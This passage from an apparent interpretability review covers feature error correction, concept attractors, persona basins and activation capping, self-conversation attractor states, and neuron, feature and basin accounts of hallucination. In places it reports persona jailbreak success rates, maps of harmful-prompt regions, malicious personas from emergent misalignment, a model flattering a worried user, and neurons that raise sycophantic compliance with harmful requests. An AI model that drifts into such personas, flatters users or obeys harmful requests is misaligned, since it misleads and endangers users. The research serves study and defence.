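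The effect is modest. A mixture of two concept directions needs a push only about 5% longer than the pure directions do. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true value of p is probably higher, because their directions match the model's features imperfectly. In a small artificial network whose features they knew, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they used directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones. But the artificial network is very different from a language model, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

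With p = 2, the residual stream cannot have more specially sensitive directions than coordinates, but superposition needs more. Any value of p above 2 removes that limit and is consistent with superposition in the stream, but it does not show that individual neurons are uninterpretable.

A direction with a high p is not necessarily a feature either. When the researchers searched for directions with the highest p, they found ones that did not otherwise behave like features. Conversely, Ferreira da Silva reports that directions from J-lens, an Anthropic method that assigns a direction to each token, failed the test in Qwen3.6-27B, though they seemed good in other respects. This lowered the researchers' confidence in both J-lens and their own test.

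*In search of natural features*, a preliminary forum post, measures error correction differently, by how much more an MLP layer amplifies strong signals along a direction than weak ones. In GPT-2 small, learned features scored higher than ordinary activations. But a search for the highest-scoring directions kept finding the same four, none of which was a learned feature. They concerned "the", spaces, continuations of words and abstract nouns. Error correction is therefore related to features, but picking out the most strongly corrected directions would not produce a list of the model's concepts.

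### When a cluster is called an attractor

Chytas and Singh (2026) claim more broadly, in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, that each concept has its own attractor inside the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and "What is the significance of Mount Doom?" have few words in common, but by layer 24 their activations are close together and far from those for questions about Star Wars. Programming languages form such clusters at layer 19 and works of literature at layer 18.

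To locate an attractor, Chytas and Singh choose the layer that best separates the concepts and average the activations for each concept there. They also approximate the layers with a single map that they apply repeatedly,

V → MV + t

where V is an activation, M a matrix and t a vector. A map of this kind has an attractor if M shrinks every distance. But Chytas and Singh allowed only matrices that do this, and fitted a separate map for each concept, so the fitted maps were bound to have attractors whether or not the model does. They do not report pushing activations away from a cluster to see whether later layers bring them back. Clusters also depended on the data: English formed two when the examples came from datasets with different styles.

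The averages are still useful. Subtracting the average for toxic text at layer 16 lowered a toxicity score from 71.6 to 37.7 when Llama 2 7B rewrote toxic comments. Another steering method, which needs paired examples, reached 39.5 but kept the wording closer to the reference text. In another test, the researchers blocked answers whose activations were too similar to the average for a fictional author the model was supposed to forget. This worked nearly perfectly for the smallest group of authors and less well for the largest, where one trained method did better.

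These applications need only an average vector and, for blocking, a similarity threshold, so they would work just as well if the activations formed clusters without any attraction. The study is therefore good evidence that related prompts have similar activations in middle and late layers, but weak evidence for basins.

### What a basin adds to a direction

The basins with known effects on behaviour all lie along directions that researchers had already found from contrasting examples. The forum version of *Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs* also lists refusal and Chinese among its directions, so the two main studies partly cover the same concepts, although in different models and layers. Basins and features may therefore describe the same structure, with the feature giving a direction in which the model's response can change and the basin giving the distance at which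 it does.

Suppose a chatbot's replies turn hostile when the projection of its activations onto a hostility direction exceeds 2. One conversation has a projection of 0.5 and another 1.8, and both replies are polite. Adding 0.5 to each makes only the second reply hostile. A third conversation has a projection of 3, and its reply stays hostile after subtracting 0.5, so an engineer might wrongly conclude that the direction has no effect on hostility. Subtracting 1.5 would make the reply polite. Such a threshold could explain why no single steering strength suits every prompt.

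The distance to the boundary could also serve as a warning. If it shrank from turn to turn, an engineer could intervene while the replies were still polite. Nobody has shown that this works for hostility. Engineers would first need to find a direction for hostility, and the boundary might move as the conversation gets longer.

A basin doesn't show what computation brought the activation there. One user may provoke the chatbot with insults and another with sarcasm, and both conversations may cross the same boundary into hostility through different neurons. The map would look the same for both, but a repair that targeted the neurons responding to insults would help only with the first. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest that researchers might eventually calculate which neurons have to switch on or off for an activation to cross into a new plateau. That would connect the two levels of explanation,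 but for now the maps show where the boundaries are without showing which neurons produce them.

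## Basins of persona and conversation

A chatbot that turns hostile may stay hostile for many turns. Each activation belongs to a single token, so something must make the hostility persist between replies. One proposal is that a language model predicts text by adopting a character, and that its earlier replies make it likely to continue with the same one. If some characters are easy to fall into and hard to leave, they would act as basins over a whole conversation.

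### Predicting text by adopting a character

The idea comes from the simulator view, which the pseudonymous writer janus set out in 2022. A model's training text has many authors, and a model can predict their next words better if it represents who is writing. On this view, the trained model can write as a physician, a villain or a conspiracy theorist, depending on the prompt, and none of these characters has a special status.

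Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many personas during pre-training, when it predicts ordinary text. Post-training, in which developers turn the model into a chatbot, then refines one of these personas, the Assistant. Users mostly interact with the Assistant, and its traits explain much of what the chatbot does.

The theory predicts that training a model on a reply will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would write it. It also implies that learning facts about a character can change a model's behaviour. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on statements such as "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German", without any examples of German replies. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German. Marks and colleagues also mention that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our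 ancestors", as if it were human, when explaining why humans crave sugar. The German replies are better evidence, because a model could pick up the phrase "our ancestors" from articles about sugar without representing any character.

Persona selection could make a model's behavior persist through a conversation even if its activations have no basins. Suppose a model's replies depend on the probabilities it assigns to two characters. At the start, it assigns 95% to a patient character who is rude in 1% of replies, and 5% to a quarrelsome character who is rude in half of them. The chance of a rude reply is about 3%. After one rude reply, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the quarrelsome character to 72%, and the chance of another rude reply rises to 37%. After two rude replies, the probabilities are 99% and 50%. It then takes about seven polite replies in a row to make the two characters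 equally likely.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant persona explains, and whether the network behind the persona also has aims of its own. The last and strongest of Beckmann and Butlin's three hypotheses is that personas are basins, a claim Marks and colleagues don't make.

### Directions with broad effects

The weakest hypothesis about persona basins is that single directions in the residual stream shift a model's behaviour in nearly all contexts. Researchers have found such "persona vectors" for traits like flattery and malice, and steering along the malice vector changes a model's answers on many unrelated subjects. The same vector helps explain emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave broadly.

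Steering of this kind works in a narrow band of middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones. Beckmann and Butlin take this to suggest that the direction selects which later computations run, although steering in late layers also leaves few layers for the change to affect. They cite another experiment in which activation along a direction tracked which tasks a model preferred. For the ordinary Assistant, activation was high for creative writing and low for phishing emails, but for a malicious persona it was high for phishing. The persona therefore seems to change the model's other representations as well as its tone.

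This hypothesis has good support for a few traits, because researchers changed the directions and saw the effects. But a direction can have broad effects without a boundary anywhere along it. A model might gradually become more malicious the further its activations move in that direction.

### A space of personas

The next hypothesis is that these directions form a space with few dimensions, so a few numbers describe most of the difference between personas. The evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who had three models play 275 roles. For each role, they combined five prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 replies, removed those in which the model had not taken on the role, and averaged the middle-layer activations for the rest. They then applied principal component analysis to these averages.

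Although each model's activations have thousands of coordinates, 4 components explained 70% of the variance between roles in Gemma 2 27B, 8 did in Qwen 3 32B and 19 did in Llama 3.3 70B. The main component was nearly the same in all three models. It had consultants and reviewers at one end, with the ordinary Assistant close to them, and characters such as bards and ghosts at the other. This component points in roughly the same direction as the Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues' measure of how assistant-like a model currently is.

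The small number of components is less surprising than it looks, because averaging over hundreds of replies removes most of the variation within a role. In ordinary chat replies, the persona components explained only 19–34% of the variance in activations. The result also depends on the list of roles, which Claude Sonnet 4 helped to write. A list with many fantastical characters will produce a large difference between fantastical and ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, which gave a similar main component. The evidence for one shared axis is therefore fairly good, but it is weaker for the rest of the space because the other components differ between models and are hard to interpret.

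### Separate regions

Beckmann and Butlin's strongest hypothesis is that persona space contains separate basins. For them, a region counts as a basin only if a model tends to converge on it, resists leaving it and behaves coherently inside it. Their candidates are the Assistant, the malicious persona and "Aura", the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the conscious entity that some users believe they have found in a chatbot.

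The main evidence offered for Aura is a conversation in which a simulated user kept pressing Qwen 3 32B about its own experience. The model's projection onto the Assistant Axis fell over the turns and stayed low, and Aura-like replies disappeared when Lu and colleagues prevented the fall. This shows that position on the axis matters, but not that there is a basin. If there were a basin, we would expect the model to resist small pushes and then move quickly once it had crossed a boundary. Without a boundary, we would expect a gradual slide under constant pressure, like the one in this conversation.

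The malicious region is also less uniform than the hypothesis suggests. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found that some models trained on harmful data behave badly while describing themselves as aligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that such training also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. The hypothesis of separate regions is much less secure than the other two.

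### Drift and activation capping

Lu and colleagues studied movement along the axis with simulated users, because a person cannot easily hold hundreds of comparable conversations. For each model and each of three simulated users, they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This happened with every combination of model and simulated user.

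They also examined whether a model's position depends on the latest message or on its previous position. A numerical summary of each user message predicted the projection of the next reply with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.53–0.77, but predicted the change from the previous reply with an R² of only 0.10. They conclude that the latest message matters most, which counts against a sticky basin. But a message about a panic attack is also evidence that the whole conversation is about feelings, so it might predict the position of the previous reply almost as well. A cleaner test would send the same message after two different conversation histories.

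One of their case studies comes closer to testing whether a model returns to the Assistant. A prompt made Qwen play a broker who arranges insider trading, and its projection dropped. Ordinary requests for explanations then raised the projection back to the normal range. Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs, after consistently answering earlier ones. Lu and colleagues interpret this as evidence of an "Assistant attractor". However, requests for explanations keep a model near the Assistant in any conversation, so those requests alone may have raised the projection.

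Activation capping works whether or not there is a basin. It sets a minimum τ for the projection of the activations x onto the axis v, a vector of length one:

x(new) = x − min(x · v − τ, 0) · v

With τ = 2, the cap adds 1.5v to an activation with a projection of 0.5 and leaves an activation with a projection of 3 unchanged. Lu and colleagues got the best results with τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-playing data, which is about the average for the ordinary Assistant. They applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

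Capping reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. It also helped in longer conversations. For example, Qwen replied more cautiously to a user whose family was worried about them, whom the uncapped model had called "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". But the researchers picked the best of many settings using the same tests, which may exaggerate the benefit. The jailbreaks had worked 65–89% of the time on the unmodified models, so at least a quarter of attempts still succeeded with capping.

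### Models talking to themselves

If a model tends to settle into certain states, they should be easiest to see when no user is steering it. The best-known example is the "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic described in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, after letting two copies of the model talk freely. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the person who ran the experiments recalls that basically all the conversations moved from consciousness and philosophy to spirals of gratitude and then to something like bliss.

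Later accounts sometimes overstate how often this happened. Ko and Geiping write that more than 90% of the conversations went through the whole sequence. But the system card gives 90–100% as the share in which the two copies quickly turned to consciousness and their own existence, according to a passage quoted on Hacker News by the commenter nightpool, who names the wrong model. The bliss state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though these tests gave the model particular tasks or roles. The tests are better evidence of attraction because their conversations began very differently.

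One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth. If every reply were 10% warmer than the last, the thirtieth would be about 17 times as warm as the opening message. The set-up also matters, because such experiments keep the conversation going. When Anthropic let Claude end conversations with itself, Claude ended them at turn 7 on average.

Other models end up elsewhere. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a forum post, reports that after 30 turns copies of GPT-5.2 tend to be designing systems together. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of later tests by Anthropic, gives the most common topic in 200 conversations per model:

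| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | 50% |

The figure for Opus 4 is far below 90%, possibly because these tests assigned each conversation one main topic instead of counting every conversation that touched on consciousness. The results also differ between versions, so an end state found in one model may not exist in its successor.

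Ko and Geiping's debates are the most systematic evidence that different models end in different states. To measure how separate the end regions are, they took the average squared distance between one model's end points and those of the nearest other model, then divided it by the average squared distance of the first model's end points from their own centre. Their scores range from 1.5 to 4.1, and they treat a score above 1 as a sign of separation. But the score is above 1 whenever the end points vary at all, even if the regions are identical. For example, if two models both end at −1 in half of their debates and at 1 in the other half, the average squared distance is 2 between the models' end points and 1 from each model's centre, so the score is 2. Only Gemini Flash scored much higher than that.

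Their other results are more convincing. Conversations with the same opening gradually separated by model, even when neither copy had a side to defend. The models retested with three random seeds ended in similar places.

Ko and Geiping also paired different models, so that each continuously pushed the other. They measured how far each model's end point moved towards its partner's usual one, where 0 means no movement and 1 means all the way. Claude Haiku moved 0.27 on average and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do the same. Knowing where each model ends up alone therefore helps to predict where it ends up in a pair. However, it does not predict how the end points also moved sideways, off the line between the two usual end points, typically by about 0.8 of the distance between them.

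### End states without attraction

Text that a model has already written can keep a conversation in the same pattern. Readers' comments on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* include two experiments with GPT-4o. Two ordinary copies wrote each other plans for consulting stakeholders, but a copy whose partner had a mystical persona wrote mystical prose. These could be two basins, or GPT-4o could be continuing the style of the preceding text. Another reader measured repetition by compressing the transcripts, and one model's shrank 57-fold. Once a transcript consists mostly of the same sentences, repeating them is the obvious continuation.

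To study how earlier replies exert this influence, Beckmann and Butlin kept the text of an Aura conversation unchanged but edited the keys and values that Qwen had stored for its own replies, moving them about 15% along the Assistant Axis in 16 layers. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, Qwen called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. On 12 other questions, the edit lowered the average score for Aura-like answers from 5.5 to 2.1 out of 9. So the persona persists partly because attention retrieves it from earlier replies. But Qwen computes the keys and values from the text, so the experiment explains how the text sustains the persona and doesn't reveal a separate attractor.

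In a related experiment, capping Qwen's activations only while it was writing had almost no effect on its position along the axis while it read the user's messages. The model therefore seems to return to a persona region each time it writes, rather than staying there throughout the conversation.

Instructions can also determine whether a model's output settles. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) repeatedly fed a model's output back to it. The meaning of the text stabilized when the instruction was to paraphrase, but kept changing when the instruction was to negate. The model was the same in both cases, so any claim about its attractors has to specify the instruction.

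The wording of the question researchers use to detect a state can have a similar effect. One forum experiment gave DeepSeek V3 1,000 long conversations and, after each, asked it to describe what it was "feeling". Its answers formed five clusters. A simple classifier could predict the cluster from the conversation with a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the clusters were equally common, it would be correct about 60% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the conversations differed in subject, and roughly a fifth were close to pornographic, which probably explains a cluster of sensual answers. The experiment didn't test whether the clusters survive a differently worded question, or whether they affect what the model writes next.

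*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes an attractor that GPT, Claude and Gemini models reach when a prompt directs their attention to their own processing. The models' descriptions of this state were more alike than those they gave in control conditions. Self-play usually ends differently in different models, so the prompt may cause much of the similarity.

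Some basins are regions of a static map. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts into 625 cells by two properties of their wording and searched for the most harmful reply in each cell. They call a connected group of cells with harm scores above 0.5 a basin. In Llama 3 8B, 93.9% of the cells they could fill were above this threshold, compared with 64.3% in GPT-OSS-20B and none in GPT-5 Mini. Each score is for the worst prompt found in a cell, so 93.9% is not the share of prompts that cause harm. GPT-5 Mini's average score was 0.47, so a slightly lower threshold would have changed its result considerably. Testers can use the maps to find weak areas, but each prompt gets a single reply, and the study does not test whether a conversation would return to a region after being pushed out of it.

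### Controls that can reveal a basin

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) shows how to separate some of these explanations. Kaplanski fed GPT-4o mini its own output for 30 steps and inserted new text at a chosen step. The insertions were 5 to 400 tokens long, and longer in later experiments. Kaplanski then clustered the transcripts by meaning and compared each run with one that had no insertion.

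Inserting about 40 tokens was enough for half of the runs to end in a different cluster from their partner, and the share levelled off at about 67%. These figures overstate the insertion's effect, because two runs without any insertion also ended in different clusters about 35% of the time due to random sampling. The insertion therefore added at most 32 percentage points. Off-topic text led to a different cluster about as often as no insertion, while 200 tokens written to fit the conversation and redirect it did so in 54% of runs.

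Varying how much of the transcript the loop keeps helps distinguish a basin from the influence of the inserted text. When the loop kept only the last 12,000 characters, the inserted text dropped out after 10 to 15 steps, and 36% of runs with 400 inserted tokens ended outside their original cluster. When the loop kept everything, about 50% did, rising to 75–80% with 1,500 inserted tokens. If the insertion had moved conversations into a new basin, most should have stayed there after the inserted text was gone. But under the shorter memory, only about 16% were still in the cluster they had entered right after the insertion. This measure partly reflects the inserted text itself, because it covers the recent transcript. Judged by the final reply alone, the figure was 27%.

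Kaplanski also tested loops in which each output replaces the previous text. Nearly all switched clusters, but only because the inserted text became the whole of the next input. When the model could see the insertion for one step but the loop did not store it, 12–32% switched. Kaplanski warns that the clusters are patterns in text and do not prove that the model has attractors inside it. The experiments used only OpenAI models.

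An engineer could use similar controls on a hostile chatbot. The engineer would first rerun the conversation unchanged to see how often the chatbot turns hostile by chance, and could then replace its rude replies with polite ones while leaving the user's messages alone. If the hostility disappeared, the earlier replies had been sustaining it. If it remained, the user's messages or the model's general tendencies would be more likely causes. The engineer would still have to run push tests, using friendly messages as the pushes, to show that there was a basin.

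### Predictions about new conversations

Lu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a map of personas can warn of harmful behaviour. They gave Qwen, Gemma and Llama 2,750 different openings, each with a role and a harmless question, and followed each one with 440 harmful questions. The first reply's position on the Assistant Axis correlated at 0.39–0.52 with the share of harmful answers to the second question. Replies close to the Assistant end were rarely followed by harmful ones. But the correlation explains at most 27% of the variance, and the axis can't distinguish some roles that differ greatly in risk. Angels and demons are about equally far from the Assistant, but only the demons often gave harmful answers.

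The maps also predict, on average, which subjects cause drift and roughly how two models will influence each other. None of the studies predicted the turn at which a particular conversation would go wrong, and most of them used simulated users or no users at all. A monitor based on activations would also have to outperform one that uses only the user's messages. Lu and colleagues' regression suggests this would be hard, since those messages alone predicted more than half of the variance in the model's position.

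## False answers explained by neurons, features and basins

A false answer fits in a single reply that researchers can check against the facts, while a hostile conversation can take dozens of turns to develop. Language models often invent false answers and state them fluently and confidently, which is known as hallucination. Different groups have explained hallucination by neurons, learned features and basins, so it is a good case for comparing what each explanation predicts and what it lets people change.

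### A few neurons that predict false answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that are unusually active when a model makes up an answer. They asked six models trivia questions, ten times each, and for each model kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. GPT-4o marked the words that gave the answer. On those words, they measured each neuron's share of its MLP layer's output m:

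contribution = |activation · w_out| / |m|

A neuron that adds a vector of length 1 to an output of length 10 has a contribution of 0.1. Subtracting the same vector would also give 0.1, so the measure doesn't depend on the sign of the activation.

Gao and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to recognise false answers from these contributions. Its L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, pushes most weights to exactly zero. They call the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has about nine H-neurons among its 459,000 neurons.

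The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on new answers, half of them false. The figures in brackets are for classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Trivia | Web searches | Biomedicine | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4% (61.7%) | 71.5% (56.1%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 63.3% (53.0%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
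| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 68.6% (58.5%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 67.2% (58.9%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

The classifiers were trained only on trivia, so their results on biomedical questions are good evidence that the neurons carry a signal that holds across more than one subject. But random neurons are a weak baseline. A comparison with a linear probe or the model's own confidence would be more useful to an engineer.

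Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained similar classifiers in six domains and tested each in all six. Across five models, the average AUROC fell from 0.783 within a domain to 0.563 in a different one. Some classifiers did much worse than chance. One trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, so it usually gave correct answers a higher hallucination score than wrong ones. However, the tasks included classifying the sentiment of financial news and spotting vulnerable code, and a wrong label is not much like an invented fact. The results therefore show that H-neurons don't detect errors in general, but Gao and colleagues didn't make a claim that broad.

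### Which neurons, and what they change

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in two small models and again found neurons that predict false answers. In Gemma 3 4B, a classifier using nine neurons scored 0.811 on trivia and 0.868 on biomedical questions without further training. But the choice of neurons was partly arbitrary. Of the 22 neurons they selected in this model across three datasets, 19 correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron, and none was selected on all three datasets.

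The L1 penalty explains why. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and the classifier needs a total weight of 2. Weights of 2 and 0 have the same penalty as weights of 1 and 1, so a little noise can determine which neuron the method reports. An engineer who then switched off only that neuron would leave the other one active.

Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises, trust misleading text, abandon a correct answer when the user doubted it, and obey harmful requests. The effect was not always steady, and as the factor rose, Gemma 3 4B gave in to users' doubts more often at first and then less often. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote compliance, and that models hallucinate because they try to give users an answer.

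None of these four tests measures how often a model invents answers to ordinary questions. When Vaddi and Vaddi set their neurons to zero in three models, the rate of wrong answers changed by 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Cavus and colleagues found that setting H-neurons to zero lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Suppressing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the fall was not specific to H-neurons.

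A fall in accuracy does not rule out the compliance explanation, because Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong. If suppression made the model refuse instead of guessing, the model would lose some lucky guesses along with many false answers. To check this, researchers need to count true answers, false answers and refusals separately. They should also test other abilities, which Cavus and colleagues did not do. Gao and colleagues themselves say that simply scaling the neurons does not give effective control.

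### A half-familiar name

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces some hallucinations in Claude 3.5 Haiku to a circuit of learned features. "Can't answer" features are active by default and promote a refusal. A familiar name activates features for known entities, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers. This happens with Michael Jordan but not with the invented name Michael Batkin.

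The circuit misfires when the model has learned the name but not the fact. Asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper by other people. Suppose a known-entity feature has activation k, the "can't answer" feature has activation 1 − k, and the model refuses when "can't answer" is above 0.5. An invented name with k = 0 leads to a refusal. A half-familiar name with k = 0.6 lowers "can't answer" to 0.4, so the model answers even if it has little information about the question.

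The researchers tested the circuit by activating the known-entity features for Michael Batkin, which caused Haiku to hallucinate that Batkin plays chess. Suppressing the same features should prevent some false answers, but it would probably also make the model refuse questions it can answer.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already used sparse autoencoders to find directions that indicate whether a model recognises something, such as an athlete or a film. The autoencoders were trained on the model before its chat training, but the directions also affected refusals in the chat version. Chat training therefore seems to have reused an existing signal. The directions also disrupted attention heads that normally carry facts about a name to the last token, so they may affect what the model answers as well as whether it answers.

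The feature account predicts that models are especially likely to give false answers about obscure facts connected to familiar names. It is unclear how many false answers the account explains, because the Haiku study presents selected successes. The researchers got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The circuit would not explain common misconceptions, because in those cases the model recalls a wrong answer.

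### Easy to corrupt, hard to rescue

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) argues that false answers form a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave. Akarlar gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, 61 openings such as "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" and sampled 20 continuations of each. For 27 openings, at least two continuations were true and at least two were false. For the Myanmar opening, the model sometimes named Naypyidaw, the capital, and sometimes Yangon.

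Akarlar then copied activations between true and false runs for eight of these openings, one layer at a time, just after the first generated token. Each layer had 24 trials in each direction.

| Change | Best layer | Average over 28 layers |
|---|---|---|
| True run becomes false | 87.5% | 68.5% |
| False run becomes true | 33.3% | 16.0% |

A deep basin for false answers would produce this asymmetry, but so would a model that is usually wrong. When Akarlar resampled answers without changing any activations, only 10.4% were true. Suppose that 70% of fresh answers are false, 20% are unclear and 10% are true, and that copying an activation merely makes the model generate a fresh answer. Copying would then corrupt 70% of true runs and rescue 10% of false ones, even without a basin.

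Akarlar ran controls for rescue but no such control for corruption. One rescue control took the copied activation from a true answer to a different question, and it worked 12.5% of the time. A control for corruption would copy an activation between two true runs of the same prompt, to measure how much damage the copying does by itself.

The rates also varied when Akarlar repeated the same intervention. The patch at layer 20 corrupted 87.5% of runs in one experiment and 58.3% in another, and its rescue rate ranged from 12.5% to 29.2%. The rescue rate rose from 12.5% with a patch at one step to 33.3% with patches at four steps. This rise is the evidence that rescue needs sustained intervention, but it is only slightly larger than the variation between repeated experiments. A more basic problem with using the method as a repair is that the engineer must already have a run in which the model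 answers correctly.

Before the model had written anything, a probe on the prompt's last token predicted how often the model would hallucinate, with a correlation of 0.776. But the correlation was not significant within any of the three main types of prompt, such as those about fictitious things, so the probe had mostly learned which types of prompt lead to more hallucinations.

### A basin that depends on the task

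Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, propose a different basin, a default state that a model's activations collapse towards when it hallucinates. This state is similar to the one produced by an uninformative prompt such as "Hello". They expect the collapse to be clearest for questions with one right answer, and weaker for summaries and for questions that invite misconceptions. To test this, they classified answers by how close their activations were to the averages for true and false answers. The table shows the AUROC.

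| Model | Factual questions | Summaries | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.983 | 0.681 | 0.741 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.984 | 0.663 | 0.738 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.727 | 0.508 | 0.607 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.704 | not tested | 0.939 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.571 | not tested | 0.944 |

The small models fit the prediction, but the two larger ones show the opposite. On another set of factual questions, Llama 3.2 1B reached 1.000 at layer 1, where it has done very little processing. The method may therefore be detecting superficial differences between the true and false answers, such as length.

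One of the theory's theorems also seems to conflict with the measurements. According to the theorem, the variance of true answers divided by that of false ones is at least C · log(n + 1), where n is the number of valid answers. This minimum rises with n, so it should be highest for summaries, which have the most valid answers. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, however, the ratio was 4.55 for factual questions and 1.45 for summaries. Unless C changes a great deal with the task, the theorem predicts the opposite.

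Cherukuri and Varshney also pushed activations towards the average activation for false answers, which raised a classifier's estimate of the probability of hallucination more than random pushes did. The classifier was trained to tell activations for true answers from those for false ones, so its estimate could rise without any change in what the model writes. The experiment used only five prompts.

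### Stored facts and facts in the prompt

It is hard to know whether a model ever learned the answer to an ordinary question. Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) avoided this problem in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory* by using LoRA to teach Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct a five-digit code for each of 1,600 invented entities. In their view, each learned fact has its own basin, and a hallucination about an unlearned fact lies outside all of them.

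They estimated the centre mᵢ of each basin by averaging the final-layer activations for several wordings of the same question. For a new question with activation h, the margin is the distance to the nearest centre:

margin = minᵢ |h − mᵢ|

The average margin was 22 for learned codes and 133 for entities the model had never seen. To catch every false answer about unseen entities, a monitor based on entropy (how spread out the model's output probabilities are) would have to reject 99.5% of correct answers, while one based on the margin would reject none.

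A simpler explanation for the false codes is that training may have switched off something like Haiku's "can't answer" features. The model refused to give codes for unknown entities before training but made them up afterwards, and the training data contained no refusals. Researchers could test this by tracking such features during training.

Liang and colleagues also tried 196 real questions about capitals, languages and continents, without any extra training. The margin again separated true from false answers perfectly, while entropy had an AUROC of 0.622. But they had calculated the centres from the correctly answered questions in this same set, averaging three wordings of each. If the test question is one of those wordings, even random activations would look like basins, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random point is about √2 times as far from the average of three other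 points as from an average of three that includes it. When the centres came only from questions about capitals, the AUROC was 0.171 for questions about languages. The margin therefore seems to detect whether a question resembles those in a list of known facts, which an engineer would need to have.

The study also covers false answers in which the model has stored the fact. Liang and colleagues taught the model one code, then put a different one in the prompt. When they used only one wording in training, the model always gave the prompt's code. When they used 53 wordings and trained the MLP layers, it could no longer read codes from the prompt at all. If the prompt's code conflicted with the stored one, this model gave the first digit of the stored code about 77% of the time, but was close to chance by the fifth digit, with no loss of confidence. The margin detected these errors poorly, because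 the activations were still nearest to the right entity's centre in 96% of cases.

The three basin studies disagree about whether hallucinations lie in a deep basin, in a default basin, or outside every basin. They may be describing different errors. Yangon is a plausible answer that the model has often seen near "Myanmar", but when the model gives a code for an entity it has never seen, it has no stored fact to draw on. If the studies do describe different errors, an engineer who is told that a false answer "is a basin" still has to ask which kind of error it was.

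### Comparing the explanations

| | Neurons | Features | Basins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 2,000 trivia questions for each of six models | Selected prompts, mainly in one model | 61 openings, standard benchmarks and 1,600 invented codes |
| Prediction | 63–76% accuracy on new factual questions, but often near chance on other tasks | Obscure facts about familiar names are risky | Perfect for unseen codes, but poor for some new kinds of fact |
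| Intervention | Scaling changes compliance, with little effect on wrong answers | Activating known-entity features causes a false answer | Copying activations rescues up to a third of false runs |
| Likely cost | Slightly lower accuracy, and unknown effects on other abilities | More refusals of answerable questions | A correct run or a list of known facts |
| Baseline | Random neurons | The same question about an unknown name | Resampling for rescue, entropy for detection |
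| Main weakness | Many other neurons carry the same signal | Unknown share of false answers explained | No control for corruption, and centres built from the test facts |

The explanations are partly compatible. A half-familiar name could activate known-entity features, which switch off the refusal, and neurons that promote compliance could make an answer more likely. Once the model has written a false first word, the rest of the sentence is likely to agree with it, whether or not the model's activations are in a basin. Features would then explain why the model answered, and a basin or the words already written would explain why it continued the false answer.

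The two explanations predict different responses to unfamiliar names. If known-entity features control refusals, a model should refuse to answer questions about people rarely mentioned in its training data. If hallucination results from a missing basin that the output layer can't detect, the model should invent an answer whether or not the name is familiar.

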